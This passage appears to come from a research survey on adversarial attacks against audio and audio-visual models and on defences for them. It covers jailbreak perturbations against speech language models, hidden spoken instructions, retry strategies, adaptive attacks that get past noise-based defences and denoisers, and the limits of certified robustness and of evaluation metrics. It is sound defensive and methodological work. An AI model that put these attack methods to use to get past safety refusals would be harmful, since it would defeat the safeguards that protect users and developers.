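| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 69 | 63 |
| Time (seconds) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 2.68 |

One step works best against the smallest perturbation but fails against larger ones. With ten steps, accuracy stays between 63% and 68% regardless of the size of the perturbation, presumably because the noise has erased part of the speech. Wu and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and perturbed recordings easier to tell apart. The same is true of recordings of "five" and "nine", so noise heavy enough to hide any perturbation will also make the words hard to distinguish.

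With three steps, processing takes about as long as the clip, so the system could barely keep up with live speech. The task is also easy, with only ten possible answers. On a second dataset, with four keywords, AudioPure used two steps and scored 91% on clean recordings and 61% under ten-step PGD. A video purifier would have to clean every frame that the model samples. If it cleaned each frame separately, differences in the leftover noise could also disturb features that depend on motion.

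### Noise and patching in speech models

For harmful requests, the defence has to preserve the model's refusal rather than its choice of category. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that audio-visual tasks lacked defences aimed specifically at jailbreaks. Several of the existing jailbreak defences for speech leave the model's weights unchanged. Feng and colleagues divide these into methods that alter the audio and methods that alter the model's internal activity.

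Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) used the simplest version of the first kind in *SpeechGuard*, which is a different work from Xin and Lv's backdoor study of the same name. They added white noise to the recording and ran the model once. Without this defence, PGD jailbroke their four models on 90% to 94% of the recordings that the models had handled safely before the attack. Noise 60 dB below the speech, a thousandth of its amplitude, cut this to between 3% and 8%. They report no significant loss of helpfulness.

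Such quiet noise probably worked because the perturbations were even quieter, averaging 62 to 68 dB below the speech. The attack stopped as soon as the model gave a harmful answer, so each perturbation was only just strong enough to work, and a small disturbance could undo it. Noise can also cause failures without an attack. With noise at 60 dB, an older model, SpeechGPT, gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests it had previously handled safely, counting a request if any of three noisy versions got a harmful answer.

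Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, change the model's internal activity instead. They assume that a perturbation acts mainly through a small set of neurons. For each neuron i in layer l, they measure how much its activation A changes between the clean recording x and the perturbed one, averaged over the L positions in the sequence:

ΔAᵢˡ = (1/L) Σₙ |Aᵢˡ(xₙ + δₙ) − Aᵢˡ(xₙ)|

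Activation patching then replaces the activations of the most sensitive neurons with those from the clean recording. A deployed system has no clean copy, so it would take the replacements from a denoised version of the input.

The table gives results for Qwen2-Audio. Usefulness is a GPT-based score from 1 to 10 for ordinary answers, and the last column gives the word error rate on clean speech.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Usefulness | Word error rate (%) |
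|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 6.77 | 2.6 |
| White noise, 5/255 | 2.4 | 5.96 | 7.3 |
| Denoiser alone | 0.8 | 6.28 | 3.4 |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 0.1 | 6.41 | 2.9 |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 3.7 | 6.80 | 3.2 |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the language model | 1.0 | 6.83 | 3.7 |
| Adding a constant to 0.1% of neurons in the audio encoder | 0.0 | 5.97 | 85.9 |

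In tests by Djanibekov and colleagues, patching stopped about as many attacks as the denoiser and preserved more of the model's usefulness. They measured attack success with patches from the true clean recording but usefulness with patches from denoised sound, so the low attack success rates show what patching could achieve with a perfect denoiser. Patching also triples the amount of inference.

The last row shows that attack success can be misleading. The test searched replies for set phrases such as "Sure", so it counted gibberish as safe, and a model that gets most words wrong passes easily.

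Djanibekov and colleagues criticise white noise for the damage it does, but the noise they used was far louder than the 60 dB noise in *SpeechGuard*, so the two findings about usefulness don't conflict. If 5/255 is the largest change to samples between −1 and 1, their noise would have more than a hundred times the power of the 60 dB noise, even for the loudest recording a file can hold.

### Voting over noisy copies

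The model can still give a bad answer to a single noisy copy by chance. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on the original input and nine noisy copies. It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the ten vectors into two clusters, and returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger cluster.

On harmful requests paired with an adversarial image, the method lowered attack success from 41.4% to 23.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Scores on ordinary questions about images changed little. The method also allows for noise in the audio, but Su and colleagues tested only images and left audio benchmarks to future work.

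Voting helps only if most of the copies give a safe answer. Suppose each of ten copies independently gives a harmful answer 30% of the time. At least six will do so in only about 5% of cases. If the rate for each copy is 70%, at least six harmful answers appear in 85% of cases, so voting makes the outcome worse. This may be why more than half of the attacks that had succeeded on LLaVA still worked. Ten runs also need about ten times the computation of one, and they take longer unless the system can process them in parallel.

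### How a defence can look stronger than it is

PGD needs a useful gradient, so a defence can defeat it by hiding the gradient without making the model any less vulnerable. For example, suppose a system rounds every audio sample to the nearest 0.01 before classifying the sound. Making a sample slightly larger usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

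The weakness is still there. A change of 0.001 takes a sample from 0.0149 to 0.0159, and its rounded value jumps from 0.01 to 0.02. In the linear violin classifier, about one in ten of the 16,000 samples lies close enough to a rounding boundary to jump in the direction the attacker wants. With an average weight of 0.01, the total shift is

1,600 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.16

which is exactly what the attacker could achieve without the rounding. To find the perturbation, the attacker can compute the gradient as though the rounding step did nothing.

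Random noise hides the gradient in another way, because the best direction for one draw of the noise may be wrong for the next. An adaptive attacker searches for a perturbation that works on average:

minimise over δ the average of L(F(C(x + δ, η)), y*)

where C is the cleaning step, η is its random noise and y* is the output the attacker wants.

Peri and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on their own noise defence. The attacks evaded it, but they succeeded less often than attacks on the undefended models and needed much louder perturbations, which are easier to hear. The 3% to 8% therefore applies only to attackers who don't expect the noise.

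Wu and colleagues tested Conv-TasNet, a speech denoiser they had trained on perturbed recordings. Accuracy was 98% on clean recordings, but 10 steps of PGD through both the denoiser and the classifier reduced it to 13%, and 70 steps reduced it to 1%. Training the denoiser further on attacks against the whole system raised accuracy under the 70-step attack to 41% but lowered clean accuracy to 90%.

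This result casts doubt on the 0.8% attack success rate for the denoiser in *SPIRIT*, although the denoisers and tasks differ. Djanibekov and colleagues computed the perturbations against the undefended model, not through the denoiser or the patches, though they argue that their defences faced a very capable attacker, who can backpropagate through the target model. *SmoothGuard* likewise used an adversarial image made for the original model. Neither result shows what would happen if the attacker optimised against the defence.

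The evidence for AudioPure is better. Its accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps of PGD, and averaging gradients over more draws of the noise hardly changed it. With five diffusion steps, larger attack budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero, as they should if the gradients are useful. Still, Wu and colleagues designed these attacks themselves, and an independent group might find a stronger one. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) observe that strong adaptive attacks have broken most defences supported only by experiments, and name adversarial training as an exception.

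### Randomised smoothing

A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. Wu and colleagues use the method from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the category that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input.

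Let p_A be the probability that f chooses the leading category A for a noisy copy of the input, and p_B the probability for the runner-up B. The function Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof asks how far a perturbation δ could change these two probabilities:

1. The proof assumes nothing about f beyond the two probabilities, so it considers the classifier that δ would harm most. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this classifier answers A whenever the noise in the direction of δ is below a cut-off. For A to have probability p_A, the cut-off must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
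2. Adding δ moves every noisy copy towards the cut-off by ‖δ‖₂. The probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) in this worst case.
3. By the same reasoning, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. A stays ahead as long as the first probability is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, this means that Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ must be larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ.

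Rearranging gives the radius within which no perturbation can change the answer:

‖δ‖₂ < R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.32. If a perturbation changes all 160,000 samples in ten seconds of sound by the same amount, the proof covers changes of up to 0.32/√160,000, or about 0.0008 per sample.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it by running the classifier on many noisy copies. If the classifier labels all ten of ten copies A, the defender can be 95% confident only that p_A is at least 0.74. If it labels all 1,000 of 1,000 copies A, that lower bound rises to 0.997. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 copies per clip. At the speed they measured for one diffusion step, running these one at a time would take about 15 hours, though batching would be faster.

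The table gives the share of spoken digits that were classified correctly with a proof at each radius.

| Certified accuracy (%) | R = 0 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, σ = 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on noisy sound, σ = 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| AudioPure, σ = 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |
| AudioPure, σ = 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

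The diffusion model helps most at large radii because it restores some of the speech before classification. But the proof requires much heavier noise than ordinary purification, and accuracy without any attack drops from 97% to 45%.

The ℓ2 attacks on AudioPure had a budget of 0.253, equivalent to changing each of the 16,000 samples in one second of audio by 0.002. Accuracy under these attacks was 84%, but only 40% of clips could be proven robust at almost the same radius. Much of this gap comes from the heavier noise. The proof must also hold for the worst classifier consistent with the probabilities, which the real classifier may not resemble.

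### Proofs for two modalities

A joint certificate must guarantee that

G(xₐ + δₐ, xᵥ + δᵥ) = G(xₐ, xᵥ)

for every pair of perturbations within the two budgets. Separate certificates for sound and video can't provide this, because each assumes that the other input is clean. If the right answer leads by 6, an attack on the sound that removes 4 fails, and so does an attack on the picture that removes 3. Together they succeed.

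Randomised smoothing extends to this case if the defender adds noise of size σₐ to the sound and σᵥ to the video. Dividing each modality by its noise level puts them on a common scale, and the same derivation gives

√((‖δₐ‖₂/σₐ)² + (‖δᵥ‖₂/σᵥ)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28. If σₐ is 0.25 and σᵥ is 0.5, a sound perturbation of size 0.2 has a scaled size of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the guarantee still covers a video perturbation of up to about 0.5. A larger perturbation to one input reduces the size of the perturbation that the guarantee covers on the other.

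*MMCert*, which describes itself as the first certified defence for multimodal models, covers a different kind of attack, in which the attacker can change only a limited number of elements, such as audio or video frames, but can change each one completely. The defence repeatedly picks a few elements at random from each modality, classifies each sample and takes a vote.

Suppose modality i has nᵢ elements, the defence picks kᵢ of them and the attacker has altered rᵢ. The probability that a sample contains no altered element from any modality is

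q = Πᵢ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. Only a share 1 − q of the samples can be affected. In the worst case, all of them would have voted for A and now vote for B, so A loses 1 − q and B gains 1 − q. Apart from small rounding terms, the theorem that Wang and colleagues prove therefore requires

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)

For example, a clip might have 100 short pieces of sound and 300 video frames, from which the defence picks five of each. If the attacker alters two pieces of sound and six frames, q is 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.81, and A needs a lead of 0.37. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25 would be enough, because they give a lead of 0.45. If the attacker alters twice as many of each, the required lead rises to 0.68 and the proof no longer holds for those probabilities, although an actual attack might still fail.

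Wang and colleagues tested the method on road segmentation and on recognising emotions from video and sound, and reported better guarantees than an earlier single-modality method extended to two inputs. The guarantee is useful against attacks that replace a few frames, but it gives no protection against the perturbations that FGSM and PGD usually produce, which change every frame slightly and so make q zero. Small samples can also lose the meaning of a clip, since five scattered pieces of sound may be enough to identify a violin but not a spoken sentence.

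Yang, Wei and colleagues derive a limit for joint attacks without using noise or voting. In the earlier example of their bound, halving the rate at which an attack on the sound can reduce the right answer's lead, from 12 to 6, would raise the limit from 0.485 to 6/√(6² + 3²), or 0.89. Their certified training uses the bound to correct modality bias, so that the lead depends less on one fragile input. The limit is proven only if the rates are true maxima, which are hard to compute for deep encoders. Overestimating the rates is safe but lowers the limit, and estimates from sample data may be too low, which would invalidate the guarantee.

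### What the proofs leave out

All of these certificates guarantee that a small change to an input won't change the output, but not that the output is right or safe. A harmful request read aloud is not an altered version of a clean input, so if the model answers it, a certificate only proves that the model will also answer slightly altered versions of the request.

A soundtrack with a hidden spoken instruction has a clean original, but the instruction usually changes it by more than the radius of 0.32. Two seconds of quiet speech with a typical amplitude of 0.02 has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.6, eleven times that radius. Perturbations that carry instructions can also exceed it. For a 15-second recording with a typical amplitude of 0.05, AudioHijack's signal-to-noise ratio of 28.6 dB corresponds to a norm of about 0.9, not counting the added echo.

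The much quieter perturbations in *SpeechGuard* would fall within the radius, so a proof against them is possible in principle. But smoothing needs a fixed set of categories to vote on, and a language model can word the same refusal in many ways. A developer would have to add a classifier that labels each reply as a refusal or an answer. The proof would then guarantee that perturbations within the radius don't change the label, even if the classifier had mislabelled the reply.

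## How robustness across modalities is measured

A robustness certificate covers a specified set of perturbations, but most of the evidence on attacks through sound and video consists of measured success rates. These rates depend on how researchers count successes, how they limit the perturbation and who judges the output. Changing any of these can shift a result by more than the difference between two defences.

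### What counts as a success

Papers measure an attack's success in different ways. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 clips right before an attack, and afterwards gets only 20 of those 80 right and still gets the other 20 wrong. One paper could report a success rate of 75%, because the attack made 60 of the 80 right answers wrong. Another could report 60%, counting those 60 as a share of all 100 clips. A third could report the error rate of 80%, which includes the 20 clips that the model got wrong before the attack. *SoundBreak* uses the first definition, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues used the third for their audio-visual classifiers.

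If ten of the originally wrong answers also become right, the first two rates stay at 75% and 60%, while the error rate falls to 70%. Researchers could avoid the ambiguity by publishing four counts: answers that stayed right, went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, and stayed wrong. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they needed.

The size of a percentage drop also depends on the baseline. Tian and Xu write that MIM lowered performance on MIT-MUSIC by 91.76% when it attacked the sound and by 96.77% when it attacked the picture. These figures fit only if the baseline is a separate model that used just the unattacked modality. With the sound attacked, the combined model scored 6.73%, which is about 91.8% below the picture-only model's 81.73%. Measured from the combined model's own clean accuracy of 88.46%, the drop is 92.4%, or 81.7 percentage points.

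A targeted attack can succeed by making the model answer wrongly or, more strictly, by making it give the attacker's chosen answer. Yang, Lin and colleagues tried to make their EPIC-Kitchens model predict the verb and noun of another, randomly chosen clip. When they attacked the sound, the undefended model still got 15.9% of verbs and 8.1% of nouns right, but only 2.6% of whole actions, down from 30.2% on clean clips. The resulting error rate of 97.4% counts every wrong answer, so the model may have predicted the attacker's action much less often than that.

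### Retries and averages

The number of attempts matters as much as the definition. In the strongest attack that Feng and colleagues tested, the attacker made 20 versions of each harmful request and succeeded if any of them worked. If each version had an independent 3% chance, at least one would work

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

of the time, which is almost exactly the 45.8% that they measured. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are easier than others, but a high rate after 20 tries is compatible with a low rate for each try.

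A second attack also had 20 tries and succeeded 22.3% of the time, so retries alone don't explain the first attack's result. The second attack changed the speed, pitch or echo of one recording. The first varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age, sex and speed, and also the language, with only 283 of its 2,000 recordings in English. Feng and colleagues class the first attack as acoustic, but translating a request changes its words as well as its sound, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

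An average attack success rate depends on what it includes. Feng and colleagues report an average of 24.5% without a defence, which covers five attacks and the plain requests. The plain requests succeeded 7.1% of the time, and the five attacks alone average 28.0%. Leaving out the plain requests also raises the average from 16.5% to 19.0% with the VoiceShield guard and from 6.4% to 7.7% with the defensive instruction.

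Tian and Xu use "Avg" for two different calculations. For the same undefended model under FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, one table gives 50.24 and another 37.50. The individual accuracies are identical in both:

(88.46 + 51.92 + 45.19 + 15.38) / 4 = 50.24

(51.92 + 45.19 + 15.38) / 3 = 37.50

Only the first average includes clean accuracy, so a reader who compared 50.24 from one table with a defence in the other would underestimate the defence by almost 13 points.

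### Why equal budgets are not equally strong

A budget has the units of whatever the attacker changes. A change of 0.001 to audio samples stored as numbers between −1 and 1 is equivalent to about 33 units if the samples are stored as 16-bit integers. For the same attack, one paper would report ε = 0.001 and the other ε = 33.

Yang, Lin and colleagues limited changes to video frames to 8/256, or about 3% of the brightness range, and changes to sound to 0.8. These two numbers can't be used to judge which change is easier to notice. On EPIC-Kitchens, the sound limit applies to the entries of a spectrogram. An increase of 0.8 raises the energy in a frequency band by about 20% if the entries are in decibels, or by about 120% if they are natural logarithms of energy.

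On CMU-MOSI, the same 0.8 applies to cepstral coefficients, which describe the shape of the spectrum. Changing one coefficient alters many frequency bands at once, so the paper's two budgets of 0.8 are not comparable with each other, let alone with a budget for pixels. The limit for text was one replaced word per sentence, which has no equivalent for audio or pixels.

Even image-like inputs can have different units. On KITTI, the budget was 16/256 for the camera picture and for both depth maps. This budget limits the change in brightness in the picture, but in a depth map that covered 80 metres on a linear scale, it would let an attack change an object's apparent distance by up to five metres.

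Attacks on spectrograms also assume unusual access, since someone who uploads a file or plays a sound can change only the waveform. There may be no waveform that produces exactly the altered spectrogram, because neighbouring columns come from overlapping stretches of sound and so constrain each other. An attack on the spectrogram shows how the network behaves, but it may overstate what an attacker limited to the waveform could do.

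Tian and Xu used a budget of 0.06 for both sound and picture when testing defences. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full budget. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and audio samples from −1 to 1, this changes pixels by about 15 out of 255 brightness levels and, for quiet speech with a typical amplitude of 0.05, adds noise with 1.44 times the power of the speech. Many image networks first rescale pixels, typically dividing by about 0.225. If the budget applied after that step, 0.06 would be only about 3.4 brightness levels.

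These choices affect any claim about which modality is more fragile. Doubling the audio perturbation budget can make the same model look more vulnerable to audio attacks.

### Testing what people notice

Researchers can compare changes to sound and picture on a common scale by measuring how often people notice them. A researcher plays a clean clip and its altered version in random order and asks which is altered. Someone who can't tell will be right about half the time. In 100 trials, guessing produces 60 or more right answers only about 3% of the time, so a score of 60 is fairly good evidence that the change is noticeable.

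The researcher can then repeat the test at several budgets for sound and several for picture, and choose one of each at which people pick out the altered clip equally often, say 60% of the time. Attacks on the sound and the picture would be about equally noticeable at these budgets, even if their values of ε differ.

A small listening test can easily miss an audible change, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that nobody can hear it. Suppose a listener hears the change in one clip out of five and guesses between two answers for the rest. That listener will be right 60% of the time, which is typically 12 right answers in 20 trials. Someone who only guesses will do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

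Models of hearing, like the one Qin and colleagues used to hide perturbations under speech, are a cheaper alternative to listening tests. They estimate how loud an added sound can be before a listener hears it over the rest of the recording. The estimate depends on the playback volume and describes a typical listener rather than the most attentive one. Video needs a similar model of how people see motion, because a perturbation that is invisible in each frame may flicker when the video plays.

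Other checks are narrower. Tian and Xu inspected attacked frames and found no perceptible changes, but this was an informal check of the picture only. Feng and colleagues had a speech recogniser transcribe a sample of their edited recordings, and the word error rate averaged 1.9%. The words were still recognisable, though a listener could have noticed the added noise or echo. Feng and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks also measure naturalness, consistency of the speaker's voice and how easily a filter detects the attack.

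### A score that can reward ignoring the sound

Tian and Xu's measure of relative improvement, RI, is meant to penalise models that look robust only because they ignore one modality:

RI = (clean accuracy + average accuracy under attack) for the defended model − the same sum for the undefended model

The average covers attacks on the sound, on the picture and on both. A model that ignores the sound should have lower clean accuracy, which the first term is supposed to penalise.

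The penalty is often too small, so a model can score better on RI by ignoring the soundtrack. On Kinetics-Sounds under FGSM, the undefended combined model has a clean accuracy of 72.42% and averages 23.61% under attack, for a sum of 96.03. An undefended network that uses only the picture has a clean accuracy of 66.08%. It keeps that accuracy when the attacker changes only the sound, and falls to 18.72% when the attacker changes the picture or both. Its average under attack is 34.50%, so its sum is 100.58 and its RI is +4.55.

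A little algebra shows why. Let p be the picture-only network's clean accuracy and a its accuracy when someone attacks the picture. Its average under attack is (p + 2a)/3, so its sum is

p + (p + 2a)/3 = (4p + 2a)/3

If a very strong attack reduces a to zero, and the combined model's accuracy to zero in all three cases, the combined model's sum is its clean accuracy C and the picture-only network's is 4p/3. RI is therefore positive whenever p is more than three-quarters of C. On Kinetics-Sounds that threshold is 54.3%, and the picture-only network is well above it. The sound-only network, at 35.99%, is below it, so its RI is negative.

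The stronger attack, MIM, makes the problem worse. The next table gives Tian and Xu's results on Kinetics-Sounds. PCL is an earlier defence designed to keep each category's features close together. Tian and Xu describe PCL as biased towards the picture.

| MIM, Kinetics-Sounds (%) | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.42 | 11.18 | 9.63 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
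| Picture-only network | 66.08 | 66.08 | 5.77 | 5.77 | +12.49 |
| PCL | 64.50 | 62.98 | 20.26 | 19.97 | +19.44 |
| Tian and Xu's defence | 71.33 | 44.72 | 16.04 | 9.99 | +15.45 |

PCL hardly uses the sound, since attacking the audio lowers its accuracy by only 1.5 points, yet it gets a higher RI than Tian and Xu's own defence. Part of its lead reflects real robustness, because PCL also keeps twice as much accuracy as their defence when the attacker changes both inputs. RI combines whether a model uses both modalities with whether it withstands attacks, so an RI score alone can't show how well the model does on each.

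RI also depends on how badly the undefended model does. On MIT-MUSIC, the picture-only network scored 81.73% on clean clips and with the sound attacked, and 11.54% with the picture attacked, under both FGSM and MIM. Yet its RI was −9.29 under FGSM and +16.03 under MIM, because the undefended combined model, which is the baseline for RI, did worse against MIM.

Tian and Xu also report the four accuracies separately, which is more informative than any sum of them. The lowest accuracy under attack shows how a model performs against an attacker who can choose what to change. Accuracy with one modality withheld would show directly whether the model uses that modality.

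### Language models as judges

Researchers often use a language model to decide whether a reply is harmful or a description is accurate. Feng and colleagues used gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which received the request and the reply as text and returned a 1 or a 0. Four graduate students labelled a sample of the same replies, and agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.858 for attack success and 0.813 for refusals of harmless requests.

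Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If most replies are refusals and each of two judges labels 80% of replies "safe", they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.84.

Even a judge this reliable can distort low attack success rates. Suppose it recognises 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. It would measure a true success rate of 46% as 45.3%, which is close enough, but a true rate of 1% as 3.9%. These errors matter most when evaluating good defences, because most of the attacks counted as successful may be safe replies that the judge wrongly flagged.

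Retries magnify the error, because the attacker needs only one reply that the judge marks as harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per reply, 20 safe replies would produce at least one false success 18% of the time. In Feng and colleagues' tests with the defensive instruction in place, the attack that edited recordings succeeded for only 2.2% of requests after up to 20 tries. Even if the judge was wrong about all of those successes, its false-alarm rate was only about 0.1% per reply. But the instruction produces many short, plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the judge may make more mistakes on longer, more evasive replies.

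Language models can also influence the labels that a benchmark treats as correct. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang and colleagues kept the original labels for most samples and had several language models relabel the rest. A label could be accepted if, for example, two of four models agreed on it, and people corrected samples with low agreement. Models with similar training may make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement with people.

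Accuracy also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless samples. About 78% of that benchmark's samples are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would be right about 78% of the time. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring harmless inputs separately and including the silent and blank inputs described earlier.

Feng and colleagues' results for individual models show why every success rate should be reported with such controls. Without a defence, the average attack success rate, including plain requests, was 5.3% for MOSS-Audio-4B and 54.0% for Voxtral Small. MOSS-Audio-4B also refused 56% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Voxtral Small. A table of attack success alone would rank MOSS-Audio-4B as far safer and omit these refusals.

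### Small tests, clean files and changing models

For an accuracy near 50% on n test clips, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which comes to about 10 points for the 104 clips of MIT-MUSIC, 5 for the 402 of AVE and 2 for the 3,103 of Kinetics-Sounds. Two defences tested on the same clips can be compared somewhat more precisely, because hard clips are hard for both. Even so, a lead of two or three points on MIT-MUSIC amounts to two or three clips.

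Of the 65 works tabulated in Jain and colleagues' survey, only four specifically attack video, and only seven use no images or video. The survey excludes preprints and classifiers without a language model, so it misses some audio-visual research, including Tian and Xu's.

Most of the audio in these studies is never played through the air. Feng and colleagues generated all their speech with software and gave the files directly to the models. They caution that their results do not directly estimate how often attacks would work on real devices. The results could overstate or understate that rate, because a room can destroy a delicate perturbation, but its noise can also make an ordinary request harder to understand.

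A company can change a closed model without renaming it, so a success rate measured in March may not apply in June. If an attack stops working, the company may have added a filter rather than made the model more robust. Researchers can record the date and version, keep the altered clips and run them again later. They can't compute gradients through a closed model, so they can't run the strongest attacks on it. The developer can run those attacks, and could publish the results in the system card, the document released with a model that describes its tests.

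### A minimum report

Most of these problems have simple remedies. A study of attacks or defences would be much easier to interpret if it reported six things:

1. accuracy on clean inputs, or for safety tests, the share of harmless requests that the model answers
2. accuracy with each modality attacked alone
3. accuracy with the modalities attacked together
4. budgets matched by how often people notice the change
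5. accuracy with random noise of the same size as the perturbation
6. for a defence, accuracy under an attack designed against it

The number of modality combinations to attack grows quickly, because a model with k modalities has 2ᵏ − 1 of them. That is three for sound and video, and seven for three modalities. A study that can't test every combination should at least attack all modalities together, because that gives the attacker the most freedom.

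The random-noise control takes the least computation. For an attack that moves every value up or down by ε, the researcher keeps the size of each change and picks its direction at random, so the noise has the same power as the perturbation. In the example of 100 clips, suppose the model gets 80 right on clean inputs, 70 with random noise and 20 under attack. Noise of that strength lowers the score by 10 on its own, and the computed pattern lowers it by another 50. If the model had also got only 20 right with random noise, the attack would have been no more effective than the noise.

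### The minimum report applied to one study

Yang, Lin and colleagues' study of three-modality models is one of the more careful in this field. The table compares its main experiments on EPIC-Kitchens with the six items.

| Item | Reported result (action accuracy) |
|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 30.2% undefended, 31.4% defended |
| Each modality attacked alone | Undefended: 0.0% in all three cases. Defended: 16.8% for frames, 22.1% for motion, 22.1% for sound |
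| Modalities attacked together | Left to future work |
| Matched noticeability | Budgets only: 8/256 for frames and motion, 0.8 for sound |
| Random-noise control | None |
| Adaptive attack | Ten-step PGD against the complete defended model |

The study meets three of the six, and they are enough to support its main claims about the weakness and the defence.

The defended model scores lower when the attacker changes the frames than when the attacker changes the sound, but this doesn't show that the frames are the weaker point, because they also carry more information. A model that never sees the frames scores 21.9%, while one that never hears the sound scores 25.6%. If those scores are taken as the best possible under each attack, the defended model reaches 77% of the best when the frames are attacked and 86% when the sound is. The remaining difference could come from the attack budgets,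 since nobody has checked whether a change of 8/256 in a frame is as noticeable as one of 0.8 in a spectrogram.

Without a noise control, it is also uncertain how much of the damage comes simply from the size of the change to the spectrogram. The paper does give some indirect evidence. When the sound perturbation was computed on a separate single-modality classifier, the defended model scored 27.1%, slightly more than the 25.6% of a model without sound. If that test used the same budget, the perturbed soundtrack was probably still of some use, so the perturbation had not simply drowned it out. However, the gap is only 1.5 points, and the two models differ in other ways.

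For anyone who accepts uploaded videos, the most important missing test is an attack on the inputs together, because the defence assumes that at least two inputs are clean. This test could use the same PGD search, with a perturbation for each input. The noise control needs no gradients. Matching the budgets would take more effort, because people would have to watch and listen.
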